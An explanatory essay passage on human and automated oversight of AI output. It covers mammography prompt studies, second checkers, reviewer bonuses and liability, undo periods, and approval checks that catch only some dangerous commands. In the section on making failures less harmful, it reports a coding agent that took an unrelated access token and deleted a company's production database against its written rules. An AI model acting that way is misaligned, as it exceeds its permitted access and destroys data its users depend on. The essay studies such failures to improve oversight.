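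The method probably works because people can no longer answer "nothing here", so they can't give up early or slip into pressing the same key. A pharmacist could name the line of each prescription most likely to be wrong, then decide whether it is. This would take longer on every prescription. Experiments of this size could also easily miss a small remaining effect. The method can't help much with omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM, because a missing test isn't on the page for anyone to pick out.

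### When and how to show the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may never form an independent view. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) explains that radiologists using older mammography software are supposed to read the image without it first, then turn it on and look again. Laboratory experiments in 2022 tested this order on volunteers, using images of which 10% showed cancer. Volunteers missed fewer cancers overall when the software's red boxes appeared only after their first answer, without raising more false alarms.

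Judging the image before seeing the box helped mostly with cancers where the box was in the wrong place. When the box was right, volunteers missed slightly more cancers if they saw it second. For cancers with no box, the order made no clear difference. So judging first seems to protect people from being misled by a wrong prompt, but not from missing a cancer that the AI fails to mark. It may even make people less thorough at first, since eye-tracking research has found that readers cover less of the image on the first look when they expect prompts afterwards.

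Letting people ask for prompts worked less well. Volunteers asked on only 34% of the images, and not reliably more often when a cancer was present, so they couldn't tell when they needed help. They missed 32% of cancers on average, compared with 26% when the boxes always appeared, but their false alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%. At those rates, they would miss six more cancers and raise 117 fewer false alarms per 1,000 images. Prompts on request would be better unless a missed cancer is at least about 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, which it may well be.

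Patterson and Kunar then studied what the prompt should say. Their 152 volunteers saw a message beside the mammogram instead of a box on it. On suspicious images, some groups saw "Cancer Present" and others saw "Cancer Likely". Two of the four groups also saw a message on all the remaining images that cancer was absent or not likely. The messages were correct about two-thirds of the time.

The group that saw "Cancer Present" on some images and no message on the others missed the fewest cancers. False alarms barely differed between groups. Volunteers depended more on the software when every image had a message, judging by how much the prompts affected what they missed. This suggests that an AI should raise alarms but avoid marking output as safe.

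Definite messages also made volunteers depend more on the software, yet the best design used a definite message. A designer trying only to reduce over-reliance would have chosen "likely" and might have let more cancers through. But the volunteers who saw "Cancer Likely" only on suspicious images missed more cancers with the message than without it. Patterson and Kunar can't explain this odd result, so the case against cautious wording is weak.

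### A second checker

A second checker is useful only for the errors that the first one misses. Suppose a pharmacist catches half of the overdoses among the weight-dependent doses, leaving 2.5 units of expected harm per dose. A second pharmacist who catches half of the remainder prevents another 1.25 units, well above the 0.5 units needed to justify a check. One who catches only a tenth of the remainder prevents 0.25 units, which is too little. These two possible second pharmacists might have the same catch rate when working alone and differ only in how much their misses overlap with the first pharmacist's.

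Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, measured this overlap by showing people the same displays twice. In one test, 21 volunteers looked for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. With 18 letters on the screen, they missed 41% of the Ts the first time and 36% the second.

| | Share of Ts missed both times |
|---|---|
| If misses were random | 15% |
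| If misses were fully repeatable | 36% |
| What happened | 20% |

If misses are random, the chance of missing a T twice is the product of the two miss rates, but if something about the display causes them, people should miss the same Ts both times. Wolfe and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the misses were random, so looking again would have found many of them.

The letters were crisp and half of the displays contained a T, so the figure may not apply to rare or subtle targets. In an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues, people searched for fainter letters on mottled backgrounds a little like breast tissue, and more of their misses were repeatable. Misses may be even more repeatable when people check AI output, since two pharmacists who read the same incomplete record will both overlook an allergy it leaves out.

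When targets are rare, several checkers can miss the same ones. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students classified blood cells without feedback. When 10% of the cells were blasts, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes of seven people missed even more. If each person is more likely than not to miss a target, adding voters makes a majority more likely to miss it. With three independent people who each miss 51.1%, a majority misses 51.6%, whereas acting on any single alarm misses 13.3%. But acting on any single alarm also increases false alarms. If each person wrongly flags 5% of healthy cells, about 14% of healthy cells will get at least one flag.

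In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram, which reduces misses. The practice is uncommon in the United States, where radiologists are already short of time. Wolfe and colleagues add that experts miss few clearly visible cancers, so the absolute gain from a second reader is small. They suggest using an AI as the second reader. An AI doesn't get bored, and its mistakes may differ from a person's.

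Two checkers don't always differ enough to catch each other's misses. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, people tended to miss the same dangerous commands as the automated check. They refused about 15% of the ones it stopped, but only 5% of the ones it let through. If the system under review is itself an AI, a different model is a better checker than another copy, for the reasons given earlier. Similarly, in the NOHARM study, teams of different models gave safer advice than single models. Before paying for a second checker, a hospital should test it on errors that the first is known to have missed.

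### Paying people to check, and holding them liable

*When Thinking Pays Off* showed why reviewers may rationally accept an AI's answer to save effort. It also tests a remedy, which is to pay reviewers a bonus for solving a case independently. In theory, the bonus should equal the value a reviewer places on the effort divided by their chance of being right. If a reviewer values the effort at 2p and is right half the time, the bonus should be 4p.

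In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures, with an AI's suggestion for each. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen to solve the picture themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p if they had chosen to solve the picture themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
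|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to solve, but gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Accuracy on all pictures | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The flat bonus mostly changed which button people pressed. Some of the matching answers were no doubt honest agreement, but participants also admitted to choosing "solve" just to collect the money. The targeted bonus improved accuracy where people had something to add. But it was also more tiring, and participants got through fewer pictures, so they gave about 15 correct answers each, compared with 16 without a bonus. The targeted bonus therefore makes sense only if the errors it prevents are worse than the work left undone.

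Neither bonus is well suited to rare, severe failures. A targeted bonus directs effort to cases where the AI is unsure, so it gives reviewers no extra reason to check an overdose that the AI recommends confidently. Paying for each real error caught doesn't work either. If one output in 20,000 contains a grave error, even a £100 reward is worth at most half a penny to the reviewer per output checked. If one output in 50 contains a planted error, a £1 reward for catching it is worth up to 2p per output.

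Liability changes the same calculation by making the reviewer share the loss from a missed overdose. Suppose again that reviewers catch half of the overdoses and that a check takes effort worth 0.5 units. For the weight-dependent doses, a self-interested reviewer will check if the expected penalty for missing an overdose is more than 400 units. Full liability for the 2,000 units of harm is well above that. But if only one missed overdose in ten is traced back to the reviewer, the expected penalty falls to 200 units and they won't check.

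Excessive liability makes reviewers too cautious. A reviewer who faced a penalty of 20,000 units would check any output with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of an overdose, although checking is worthwhile only when the chance is above 1 in 2,000. They might also overrule correct advice to protect themselves.

Liability can't prevent the misses that happen however hard a reviewer tries. Wolfe and colleagues point out that juries struggle to believe a radiologist could overlook a visible tumour without being negligent, even though careful people miss visible things at random. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) warns that overseers can end up responsible for outcomes they had no real power to influence. When a reviewer has ten seconds per case, it makes more sense to hold the hospital or the vendor liable, since they can allow more time, pay for a second reader or redesign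 the product.

### Making failures less harmful

According to the AI Incident Database, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses, on 24 April 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. It then used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, in nine seconds.

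The volume held the live database, and its backups seemed to have gone too. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to the company's Railway account. Crane complains that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that the deletion ran immediately. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API, which the agent used, did not.

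The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When asked afterwards what had gone wrong, the agent listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of what caused it, but the episode does show that an agent can break rules it has been given. A token that only allowed the agent to manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent's reasoning.

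Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway, which keeps separate backups off site, had recovered the database by 27 April. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface could now also be undone for 48 hours.

An undo period reduces L rather than p. Suppose a permanent deletion does 2,000 units of harm and a reversed one does 10. If people notice 95% of deletions in time to reverse them, the average harm falls to about 110 units. Reviewers would have to catch nearly 95% of dangerous commands beforehand to reduce harm as much, but in Anthropic's test they caught 13.6%. Deletions are much easier to notice afterwards, because a missing database becomes obvious within minutes. With L at 110 units, a half-unit check that catches half of the failures is worthwhile only if more than about 1 command in 110 is destructive, so people could also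 stop reviewing most commands and concentrate on the few that nobody can undo.

This works badly for failures that are hard to notice or impossible to reverse. An agent that alters one price in a thousand may go unnoticed until long after the 48 hours, and nobody can recall a leaked password or an injected drug. Hospitals can still limit the damage, for example by capping the dose a pump will accept. Such limits inconvenience people who have a good reason to exceed them, and companies have to store data that a customer wanted deleted. These drawbacks seem minor for most systems.

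### People or machines?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to monitor them for anomalies, interpret their output, and disregard, override or reverse it. Overseers must also stay aware that people can come to follow a system's output automatically or too readily, a requirement that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes.

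Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. The physicians in Pakistan described earlier scored lower when the AI gave them wrong advice, despite their training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that overseers also need practice on cases where the AI is known to be wrong, information about its limits at the moment of decision, and the freedom to overrule it without harming their careers. That freedom is hard to maintain when overseers have a target for cases per hour.

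Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want developers to rebuild AI agents around the needs of the person overseeing them. They argue that oversight "degrades the overseer", because people who mostly approve an agent's work lose the skills they need to judge it. Poor oversight could then make the agent worse. If a developer trains the agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent will learn to write smooth summaries instead of ones that expose problems.

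Besides planted errors, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose that agents present related actions together for review and that, before a high-stakes approval, users answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. They also propose that employers rotate staff, enforce breaks and have people regularly do the work without AI, and that no one approve an output if they would gain from its approval. They admit that users may dislike designs that reduce over-reliance, and they haven't tested the proposals together.

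The alternative is to move routine checks to machines. Anthropic made automated checking the default in its coding agent after the check stopped 89% of dangerous commands in a test. Some people go further and expect better-aligned AI to make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that this expectation relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them.

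Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, so the two camps disagree about what to do with the rest. On present evidence, machines should do the repetitive checking, because people do it badly and redesigned prompts have not been shown to close a gap of that size. People should keep the decisions that depend on information the machine doesn't have, such as whether a customer really wants their data deleted. There should be few enough of these decisions that each gets proper attention.

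Overseeing an agent involves more than approving or rejecting single actions. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, distinguish auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it as it runs, and steering it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments cover only how people review outputs, usually in artificial tasks, so there is little evidence about how well people do the other parts of oversight. Automated checks need testing too. If a machine that stops 89% of dangerous commands becomes the only check, planted errors are one of the few ways to find out which commands it misses.
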